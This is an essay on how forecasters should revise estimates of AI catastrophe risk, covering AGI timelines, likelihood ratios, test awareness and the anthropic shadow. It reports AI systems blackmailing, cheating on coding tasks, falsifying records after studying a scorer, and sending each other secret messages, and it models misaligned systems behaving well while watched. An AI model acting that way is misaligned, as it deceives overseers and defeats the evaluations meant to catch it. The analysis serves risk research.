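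Weaker systems may still provide a little evidence. Suppose each release of a weak system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if alignment is hard, and no chance if it is easy. After 100 harmless releases, the forecaster's probability that alignment is hard falls from 30% to 27.9%, and her estimate of the risk from an advanced system falls from 19.4% to 18.2%. One harmless arrival of an advanced system would have lowered that estimate to 10.6%. This calculation overstates the evidence from the weak systems because it counts the 100 releases as separate tests, when many of them would be slight variations on the same model.

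It therefore makes more sense to measure exposure to risk by AI's capability than by calendar years. In the rule for quiet periods, a forecaster can redefine F as the share of her risk due before AI can, say, do nearly all the work of an AI company, rather than the share due before 2040. If that share is 20%, she should lower her estimate from 10% to 8.2% once AI reaches that level without a catastrophe, whether in 2028 or 2045. If progress stalls far below that level for ten years, she may change her forecast of when AI will reach it, but she should hardly change her estimate of how dangerous AI will be.

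Time matters for some dangers from AI. Misuse of a capable system can happen in any year after its release, and people might lose control gradually over decades. For these dangers, a forecaster should consider how capable systems are, how long they have been that capable, and how much they have been able to do in that time. A year without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety if the system spent it in a sealed laboratory than if it spent it running companies.

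McAleese expects an aligned superintelligence to prevent most other existential risks, so in his model the total risk nearly stops growing once superintelligence has arrived without causing a catastrophe. Someone who agrees should put the risk for the rest of the century well below 10.6%, but someone who expects many competing systems, none able to control the others, should not go that low.

### What non-arrival implies about timelines

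If advanced AI hasn't arrived, forecasters should change their views about when it will. Davidson (*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, 2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year she learns how much effort people have put into AI, and that nobody has yet built AGI.

In the simplest version, each year has the same unknown chance of success. If she thought at the start that the chance was 1 in N, then after n years of failure, under Davidson's preferred assumptions, she should think that the chance for the next year is:

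1 / (N + n)

Davidson's central guess for the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 300. By the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year had fallen to 1 in 364, which implies a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The yearly chance falls with each failure, as it does for the forgetful searcher. The framework has no final year by which AGI must arrive, which Davidson lists as a weakness because it can't represent the belief that AGI will probably have arrived by some particular date.

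He also shows why people who start with high expectations have to revise them more. A traveler arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she first put the chance of rain on any day at 1 in 2, she should now put it at 1 in 12, but if she started at 1 in 50, she should only lower it to 1 in 60, because she already expected most days to be dry.

The same is true of slow AI timelines. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, then under Davidson's central guess, those six extra years of failure would lower the chance of AGI within the following 16 years from 4.22% to 4.16%. For someone who started with a first-year chance of one half, the estimate would fall from 19.8% to 18.4%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't be built soon. In his framework, anyone who gave it much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have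 thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

He then tries counting effort instead of years. One version counts each 1% increase in AI researchers' total work to date, and another counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% if he counts years, 8% if he counts research and 15% if he counts computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power contains about 231 increases of 1%, whether it takes one year or ten. So if computing power grows quickly, a short period without AGI can contain many failures, but the years ahead will also bring many more chances to succeed.

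The framework ignores how capable AI already is. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By 2026, AI systems can do a large part of the work of the companies that build them, so it probably makes the forecasts too low.

#### Recent revisions

The fact that an event hasn't happened yet can, by itself, only move a forecaster's median date later. Many recent revisions have moved dates earlier, so other evidence must have outweighed it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Three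 more months without one should have moved their dates later by a few weeks at most, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists a new version of METR's measurements among the reasons for the change. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

These forecasters have also lengthened their timelines and then partly shortened them again. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the timeline in *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress, was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says that their timelines were by then between their original ones and those of late 2025.

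A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would make its forecasts more certain. It replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily increase. If AI turns out to be further away than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more years. The forecaster in the running example also becomes less certain if AI reaches her threshold.

McAleese reports that in August 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The two forecasts may not use exactly the same definition, but the date seems to have moved about nine years earlier during four years in which AGI did not arrive. Someone who lowered her P(doom) over those years because nothing had happened would have been relying on weaker evidence than the change in the forecast.

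Forecasters who are confident that AI will arrive soon may face a harder problem. Suppose one of them gives an automated coder an 80% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, a 10% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, she should give "later" and "never" 50% each. Her forecast then depends entirely on two numbers she may have given little thought to, because most of her probability was elsewhere.

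People find this step difficult. Teigen and Keren tested it in 2007 with a question about a bus that leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. A passenger arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing the bus. Most people said his chance of catching it was 10% or 90%. It is 50%, because he can rule out the 80% of days on which the bus would have come while he was waiting.

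### When the missed event was unlikely anyway

When a very unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster's P(doom) should usually change very little, unless a large part of it depends on that event. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, this was true of the superforecaster who gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance. If 2030 ends without it, their P(doom) should fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

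A quick way to find such cases is to multiply the chance of the event by its relative risk. The result is the share of P(doom) that passes through the event. For this superforecaster it is 0.5% × 100, or 50%. Dividing what is left by the chance that the event doesn't happen gives the factor by which the estimate should change:

(1 − share) / (1 − P(C))

One of the study's experts gave the same event a 5% chance and a relative risk of 3. The share is 5% × 3, or 15%, so the expert's estimate should fall by about a tenth if the event doesn't happen. In the running example, the share is 30% × 2, or 60%, so the estimate falls from 10% to 5.7%. McCaslin and colleagues also calculate that if developers haven't had to shut down an expensive power-seeking AI by 2050, the experts would multiply their estimates by 0.6, lowering their average from 17% to about 10%.

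The superforecaster should already have begun this reduction. They gave their answers in July 2023, and by October 2026 a little over two fifths of the time to the end of 2030 had passed. If the 0.5% was spread evenly over that period and the event hasn't happened, their estimate should be about 0.08%. They probably won't feel any safer, since they were already 99.5% sure the event wouldn't happen.

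How AI misses a threshold can matter too. The 5.7% in the running example is an average over all 700 futures in which the deadline passes. Suppose that in 200 of them, evaluators report in December 2030 that a model came very close to copying itself, and 20 of those 200 end in extinction. In the other 500, no model comes close, and 20 end in extinction. The forecaster should then stay at 10% after a near miss and go down to 4% if no model came close.

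## Deciding which observations justify a lower estimate

Besides deadlines that pass without incident, a forecaster will hear other good news over the next few years, including reports of well-behaved AI systems, progress in safety research, contained accidents, and new laws. To decide whether any of it should lower her P(doom), she can ask how much more probable the news is if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. If it is equally probable either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should not change.

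The forecaster in the running example starts at 10%. News that is half as probable in futures that end in extinction as in safe ones should lower her estimate to 5.3%. To fall to 1%, she would need news that is 11 times as probable in safe futures as in those that end in extinction. Good news that she already expected can't lower her estimate that far. If she was 99% sure of it, for example, only 10 of her 1,000 futures lack it. Even if all 10 end in extinction, the other 990 still include 90 of her 100 extinctions, so her estimate can't fall below 9.1%.

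Strong reassurance therefore has to come from events that seemed unlikely. The table gives group medians for four such events from Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration. The likelihood ratios assume that the worried group starts at 25%, and they are rough because they are calculated from these medians.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | P(doom) if it happens | Likelihood ratio | Skeptics: chance | P(doom) if it happens |
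|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 5% | 0.10% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for six months | 5% | 9% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.09% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 0.33 | 5% | 0.05% |
| The US and China join an intergovernmental AI safety body | 25% | 17% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.10% |

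The skeptics started at about 0.1%, so only the fall in investment would change their estimate much.

### Good behavior by capable systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, treat the good behavior that millions of people see from AI every day as important evidence. Their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce AI with alien goals, and that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors reply that people constantly put AI in situations absent from its training data, yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They say the theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

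Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this. In a passage that Barnett and his co-authors quote, they point out that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is little evidence of what it wants, because developers train it until it says so. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. adds that the best current models probably know when someone is testing them. S.K. also thinks that an AI may not bother to rebel unless it knows it can escape or take over. If so, a dangerous system would behave like a safe one until it knew it could succeed, and good behavior before then would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

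Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. People can dismiss it because they have eaten a great many cookies at work and almost none were poisoned. There is no similar record for AI systems that could take over the world, since no such system has existed. The comparison shows why a forecaster needs a starting probability, but not that it should be tiny.

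#### How much test awareness weakens a test

How much a forecaster can learn from good behavior depends on whether the model can tell a test from a real situation. Suppose she thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being misaligned. Evaluators give it what looks like an unguarded chance to copy itself. If the model is misaligned, it takes the chance 70% of the time when it believes the situation is real, but 5% of the time when it recognizes a test. An aligned model declines 98% of the time in either case.

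| How often the model recognizes the test | Chance of passing if misaligned | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance it is misaligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0.31 | 12% |
| Half the time | 62.5% | 0.64 | 21% |
| Nine times in ten | 88.5% | 0.90 | 28% |

If a model recognizes the test nine times in ten, the test loses most of its value as evidence for a lower estimate. Running more tests of the same kind helps little, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others. Evaluators would learn more by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or by checking what models do in ordinary work.

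These numbers are invented, and S.K.'s claim about current models is an opinion rather than a measurement. But METR found that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had studied OpenAI's scorer and falsified records, which shows that some systems pay attention to how people judge them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raises a more general worry in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He treats situational awareness, a model's apparent grasp of its own circumstances, as a symptom of something complex that nobody can fully explain or predict. On that view, signs of test awareness make good test results less reassuring and also show how poorly people understand the systems.

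The attack also counts against part of S.K.'s argument. Hundreds of agents joined a conspicuous attack that gave them no prospect of taking over anything, and people found out. If today's systems reveal their faults this readily, their good behavior elsewhere is better evidence than S.K. allows, though this may change as systems get better at judging when they would be caught. Nobody caught the agents plotting to kill everyone, but the attack makes it harder to describe AI's record as simply good.

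#### Whether the theory is unfalsifiable

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of incident as evidence, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect if AI had alien drives. If such incidents are evidence for their view, then by the law of total probability, an absence of them would have been evidence against it. Suppose a serious incident has a 60% chance of happening in a given year if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. An incident then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a year without one has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. Someone who gave hard alignment a 30% chance should raise that to 46% after an incident, or lower it to 20% after a year without one.

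Barnett and his co-authors say the incidents support the opposite conclusion, because blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings. S.K. replies that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began writing obsessively about spirals, and nobody has explained why. Some humans with enormous power have killed millions of people, so human faults in a superintelligence wouldn't be very reassuring. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to settle whether AI's faults are alien or human.

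The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest for a narrower claim, that AI will behave well until it can take over and will then kill everyone. People who expect AI to behave well forever make the same predictions until that point, so good behavior can't favor either view, and both sides have to rely on their starting probabilities. The claim may still be true, but anyone who is nearly certain that it is true, or nearly certain that it is false, needs a very strong argument, because the observations so far can't justify that certainty.

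### Reading models' internals

Tools that show what happens inside a model could work even if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave might still contain detectable signs of that plan.

The question about violent language in the first table required researchers to back up the model's perfect record with "robust theoretical reasoning". Several worried participants told Rosenberg and colleagues that meeting this requirement would reassure them, because it would take a deep understanding of language models. They would therefore have lowered their estimates for reasons unrelated to violence.

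A forecaster who learns only that a tool for detecting deception works should usually lower her estimate a little, mainly because people will now catch more problems. The reduction should be small because the tool might still find something alarming. To interpret a clean result on a particular model, she needs to know how often the tool would miss a deceptive one. Researchers can estimate this by training some models to deceive and checking how many the tool flags. If it flags 60% of them and 5% of honest models, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, which would lower a 30% chance that a model is misaligned to 15%. But deception that arises by accident may look different from deception that researchers train in. If the tool would catch only 20% of the accidental kind, a clean result lowers the chance only to 27%.

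A forecaster can also watch whether the best systems continue to reason in readable text. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-3 becomes misaligned, and its developers don't notice because they can't read its reasoning. According to S.K., *AI 2027* acknowledges that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the AIs that automate research still thought in mostly faithful English. The reasoning must be faithful as well as readable because penalties may only teach a model to hide its bad intentions, as they may with lying.

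### Alignment methods that keep working

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. They say language models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without anyone discovering a single solution to alignment. They also have a theoretical reason to expect this to continue. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts every parameter of a model directly, while evolution can shape a brain only through its genes. They therefore think training is more like upbringing than like evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their comparison and which gave humans desires that nobody would have predicted. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, they argue, will reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have also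 condemned extramarital sex, and that this has worked less reliably.

The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 would look much the same whether alignment methods were going to keep working or fail at a higher level of capability. A fairer test is to choose a method in advance and apply it, unchanged, to a more capable model. Suppose a method that works on one generation has a 95% chance of working on the next if alignment is easy, and a 60% chance if it is hard. Each success would then multiply the odds that alignment is hard by 0.63, and three in a row would lower the probability from 30% to just under 10%. The evidence would be weaker if developers had to repair the method each time, because they can repair only the faults they notice.

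The calculation also assumes that failures appear gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. They say engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do it. Barnett and his co-authors answer that there is a long range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through this range, giving people time to notice problems and correct them.

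They are probably right that the range exists, but that doesn't tell us how long AI will spend in it. Developers could test a method on many generations of systems if AI takes ten years to pass through the range, but may be able to test it on only one if AI takes six months. Successes near the top of the range should also count for much more than successes with GPT-1, which nobody feared would resist control.

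### Failures that people catch and contain

When an AI failure is contained, a forecaster can give the bad news of the failure and the good news of the containment separate likelihood ratios. Suppose an AI system escapes its test environment and its developer stops it within a day. She thinks an escape is twice as likely in futures that end in extinction as in safe ones. Given an escape, she thinks developers would stop it this quickly 50% of the time in futures that end in extinction and 80% of the time in safe ones, a ratio of 0.625. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.25, so her estimate rises from 10% to 12%.

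Someone who already assumed that systems would escape might give the escape a ratio of only 1.1. The whole event then has a ratio of 0.69, so the same news lowers her estimate from 10% to about 7%. This may be one reason people react so differently to the same incident. Forecasters also have a reason to write down in advance how many failures they expect, since it is easy to claim afterwards that a failure was no surprise.

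A long list of contained failures can be misleading because it leaves out any that nobody noticed. It is more reassuring if outsiders regularly search for problems and find that developers had already caught them.

An absence of failures can also be reassuring. The experts in the study by McCaslin and colleagues would multiply their estimates by 0.6 if developers had not shut down an expensive power-seeking AI by 2050, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.55. This is fairly strong evidence, but it would not be available until 2050, and the experts would need to know why no shutdown had happened. Developers might have had no reason to shut anything down, or they might have decided that the system was too profitable to lose.

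### A stall in capability

The worried group's estimate would fall from 25% to 10% if investment in AI collapsed by 2030. A shortage of money alone can't easily explain such a large drop, because the estimate covers the period to 2100 and investors could return long before then. The drop makes more sense if participants would see the collapse as a sign that AI had reached a technical limit, or would expect researchers to use the delay to make AI safer. A recession that cut investment for five years would justify a much smaller reduction.

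Rosenberg and colleagues report that a slowdown would also reassure many skeptics about this century, since they already expected AI to become a serious threat only later. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 2% chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance that it does so before 2100. A delay of some decades could halve the 0.1% without changing the 2%. She should say which estimate she has lowered, since readers could easily confuse the two.

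### Stronger institutions

Three of the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration said they lowered their estimates because of the response to AI in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and most of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement. Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original estimate had mostly left out.

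Moving from 60% to 30% implies a likelihood ratio of 0.29. For the attention alone to justify this, it would have to be three and a half times as probable in safe futures as in catastrophic ones. That seems too high, because people also pay attention when a danger is becoming obvious. The move from 25% to 20% needs a ratio of only 0.75, which is easier to defend. The third participant was mainly correcting an omission, so other people can learn little from that change about how to respond to new laws.

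#### How much mitigation would help

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave separate answers for "business as usual", where organizations and governments add no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

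The experts expected reasonable mitigation efforts to reduce the danger noticeably but leave much of it in place. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. But all 24 stayed above 5%, so a risk that started at 12%, for example, would have fallen by less than 60%.

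The results are a poor guide to the risk of extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, explains that an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion of damage, by Carlsmith's figures.

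The experts also assumed that the mitigations happened, so a forecaster still has to estimate how likely they are. Suppose she puts P(doom) at 12% under business as usual and 7% with mitigations, and thinks mitigations have a 40% chance of happening. Her overall estimate is then 10%. If governments and companies adopt the mitigations, she should lower it to 7%, unless their decision is evidence of new danger.

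#### The pauses, laws and accord of 2026

That condition often fails, because a law or a pause can itself be a sign of danger. But most people who heard about the responses to AI in 2026 already knew about the incidents that came before them.

In the earlier example of an incident followed by a safety law, the incident raises the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 30%. If Congress then passes the law, her estimate falls to 20%, and if it clearly won't, her estimate rises to 40%. The law is reassuring even though 20% is twice her original estimate. If she treated the law as further bad news, she would be counting the incident twice, and if she let it bring her estimate below 10%, she would be forgetting the incident.

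Expensive responses are also more reassuring, because a company that took the danger lightly would be less likely to choose them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would take an expensive step, pausing training of its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The decision could also mean that OpenAI knew of problems that outsiders didn't, and it falls far short of the pause in the first table, which would take enforced international agreements.

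The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. A company that meant to ignore it could sign as readily as one that meant to keep it, so the signatures have a likelihood ratio near 1. An auditor's report that led a company to delay a profitable product would be much better evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, but the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Whether this is reassuring depends on what a forecaster expected. One who thought the incidents of 2026 would lead to nothing can lower her estimate a little, while one who expected a serious incident to bring binding national rules in the United States should so far be more worried.

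### One forecaster's revision

In 2025 one forecaster published a P(doom) of 3.38%, based on 11 claims that would each prevent catastrophe if true. A year later the forecaster reassessed the same claims using evidence from 2026, and raised the probability of some and lowered the probability of others.

The forecaster became more pessimistic about whether greater intelligence makes AI more moral, because more capable systems had still broken into other people's databases and sent each other secret messages. They became more optimistic that people could identify and stop a misaligned AI, now giving this a 30% chance, because the year's incidents had alarmed companies and officials into paying attention without being catastrophic. The forecaster concluded that these incidents had disproved the idea that AI would jump from harmless to lethal with no warning. This conclusion is too strong, since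 small incidents could still come before a sudden jump, but they are more likely if danger grows gradually.

Together, the changes raised the estimate based on the 11 claims only slightly, from 37.5% to 42.2%. The chance of a narrow escape rose from about 7% to 15%. Yet the final P(doom) rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because the forecaster changed how they adjusted for other people's opinions. In 2025 they had been reassured by the silence of AI developers and government officials, who would presumably have spoken up if they saw real danger. By 2026 many insiders had spoken up, and the forecaster decided that the earlier silence had meant little, because competition and politics would have kept people quiet anyway, which gives such silence a likelihood ratio near 1.

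The forecaster also reduced the weight on superforecasters' opinions from 80% to 60%. The new figure combines the superforecasters' 0.88% with the forecaster's own 42.2%. Applying the new method to the forecaster's earlier estimate of 37.5% would have given 15.5%. About two points of the 14-percentage-point increase therefore came from what the forecaster had learned about the 11 claims, and the other 12 came from deciding that their earlier reasons for reassurance were too weak.

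## Whether humanity's survival counts as evidence

The rule for quiet periods treats survival as ordinary evidence of safety. But if AI had killed everyone, no forecaster would be left to observe it and raise an estimate, so some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all about the danger.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to a dangerous hypothesis, under which the chance of extinction in each decade is 50%, and a safe one, under which it is 1%. Out of 1,000 futures, 500 are dangerous and 500 are safe, and humanity survives the first decade in 250 of the dangerous ones and 495 of the safe ones. If she is alive at the end of the decade, she is in one of those 745 futures, so ordinary updating lowers her credence in the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 250/745, or about 34%. A forecaster who thinks she was bound to observe survival under either hypothesis stays at 50%.

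After a safe decade, someone who updates in the ordinary way and someone who keeps the dangerous hypothesis at 50% should both become less worried. At the start, the chance of extinction within two decades was 38.5%. After the first decade passes safely, ordinary updating puts the chance of extinction in the second at 17.4%, while keeping the hypothesis at 50% puts it at 25.5%. The two agree that the first decade's danger has passed, but disagree about whether surviving it shows that the danger was smaller than they feared. This disagreement matters more over time. After ten safe decades, ordinary updating reduces the probability of the dangerous hypothesis to 0.1%, while the other view leaves it at 50%.

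### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known argument for distrusting survival as evidence. Scientists often estimate the risk of a natural catastrophe by counting how often it has happened. But they can only do this on a planet where no past catastrophe prevented observers from existing, so the worst catastrophes are missing from the record.

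Their model has two probabilities. P is the chance that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happened during some stretch of the past, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. In their example P is 50% and Q is 10%. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and only 50 of those, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, the true chance divided by the chance that survivors would find is:

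(1 − P + PQ) / Q

This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that, for events that would certainly kill everyone, people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument to particle colliders. The physicists Hut and Rees had argued that colliders are safe because more energetic natural collisions have occurred on the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that anyone able to check this must live on a planet that was not destroyed. They focus mainly on natural hazards and say it is generally difficult to learn about human-made ones from the distant past, so applying their argument to AI extends it.

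### Why a biased record can still be reliable

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, does not dispute that someone who already knows the chance of an eruption is 50% should expect survivors to find eruptions in only 9.1% of past periods. But Thomas argues that it doesn't follow that someone who finds eruptions in 9.1% of past periods should infer a chance of 50%, because if the chance were that high, there would probably be nobody left to look.

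Suppose geologists study 11 periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 9.1%, and they know that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

| | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39.1% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 38.6% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

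The second row favors the 50% chance by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the first row favors the 9.1% chance by about 280 to 1. Together they favor 9.1% by about 72 to 1. Geologists who counted eruptions without considering survival would get exactly the same ratio. Thomas says the shadow argument is wrong because it leaves out the first row. If every eruption is fatal, as in the two-hypothesis example, all survivors find an empty record, and the first row is the only evidence.

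A defender of the anthropic shadow could object that survivors should not use the first row, since they couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas answers with an example in which Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where she was never at risk. Jill could have looked at Earth and found everyone dead, so Earth's survival is clearly evidence for her. She can tell Jack everything she knows. The only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which doesn't seem relevant to how often eruptions happen. So if Jill should lower her probability for the dangerous hypothesis to 34%, Jack should too.

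### The assumption about observers that decides it

A forecaster can stay at 50% by treating her own existence as certain under both hypotheses. *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests this reasoning with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again. If her survival were no evidence about which gun she had picked, she would have no reason to prefer either one. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. One commenter who had defended treating existence as certain largely conceded after seeing this version, though he remained uncomfortable with the idea that anyone could have observed not existing.

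The shadow argument is more plausible if the universe contains many inhabited planets. Some observers will then survive whether the danger is high or low, so a forecaster might not be surprised to be one of them. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* uses this idea to argue that, if there are many versions of Earth, avoiding a nuclear catastrophe is weaker evidence that the world is stable.

What she should conclude then depends on her reference class, the set of observers from which she considers herself a random sample. Suppose 1,000 planets all face the same danger. They have equal populations, and to keep the example simple, nobody lives beyond the second decade. People reach that decade on 500 planets if the dangerous hypothesis is true and on 990 if it is false. A forecaster in the second decade could reason in several ways:

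| Assumption about observers | Dangerous hypothesis |
|---|---|
| There is one planet, and she could have been anyone who ever lives on it | 34% |
| There are many planets, and a hypothesis is more probable the more observers it implies | 34% |
| There are many planets, and she could have been anyone in either decade | 40% |
| There are many planets, and she could only have been someone in the second decade | 50% |
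| Her existence is certain under both hypotheses | 50% |

The 40% combines ordinary updating with the "doomsday argument", according to which people are unlikely to be unusually early in history and should therefore expect a shorter future. Only the last two assumptions give the full shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that the narrow reference class in the fourth row is arbitrary, and that nobody knows how to define "the same point in history" for both people on Earth and aliens.

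Even that narrow class gives 50% only if the danger is the same on every planet. If half the planets were dangerous and half were safe, survivors would live on 250 of the dangerous planets and 495 of the safe ones, and the answer would be 34% again. The difficulty of aligning AI might be much the same everywhere, but companies surely take precautions on some planets and not on others.

Thomas instead assumes that once people know who they are, they should match their confidence to the known chances, even if the outcome would affect how many people exist. If the chance of an eruption is 50%, Jack should start from 50%, just as he would for a coin. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends a general version of this principle, which Thomas accepts is controversial. Still, the alternatives that preserve the full anthropic shadow seem worse, since one leads to terrible decisions about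 guns and the other needs a reference class that nobody can define, so a forecaster has good reason to count survival in the ordinary way.

### Bounds from humanity's long survival

If survival counts as evidence, humanity's 200,000 years should show that natural risks are small. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant natural extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then look for values of μ that would have made humanity very unlikely to survive this long.

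| Record of survival | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | about one in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 10% |

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 870,000 if the survival of the whole genus Homo is counted. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction between now and 2100 is less than 0.01%.

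To account for the selection problem, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step comes at random, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because the few species that produced scientists would have done so within about 1,000 years if extinction typically came within that time, and those scientists would find a much shorter history than ours.

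The bounds fail if the step always takes about 200,000 years, because then all scientists would find a history at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed duration implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (their own formula gives nearly 1 in 500 million). They argue that anyone who believes humanity was that lucky can't rule out scientists appearing early by luck instead. They also point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

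Other evidence supports the bounds without relying on humanity's survival. Typical extinction rates for mammals fall below the highest bound, as do the rates of mass extinctions. If humanity had narrowly escaped extinction repeatedly, those escapes should also have left traces. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and report that most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

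Thomas thinks the correction for selection was unnecessary. The correction assumes that humans survived long enough to become scientists, but he argues that this survival is evidence of a low extinction rate. Including that evidence restores the original bounds, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. The two sides therefore arrive at nearly the same estimate of the risk, though they disagree about the method.

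Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, set an upper limit on how often planet-destroying events happen without treating survival as evidence. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could stop them from forming. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these events happen at most about once in a billion years. Thomas calculates that simply counting survival as evidence would give a somewhat lower limit.

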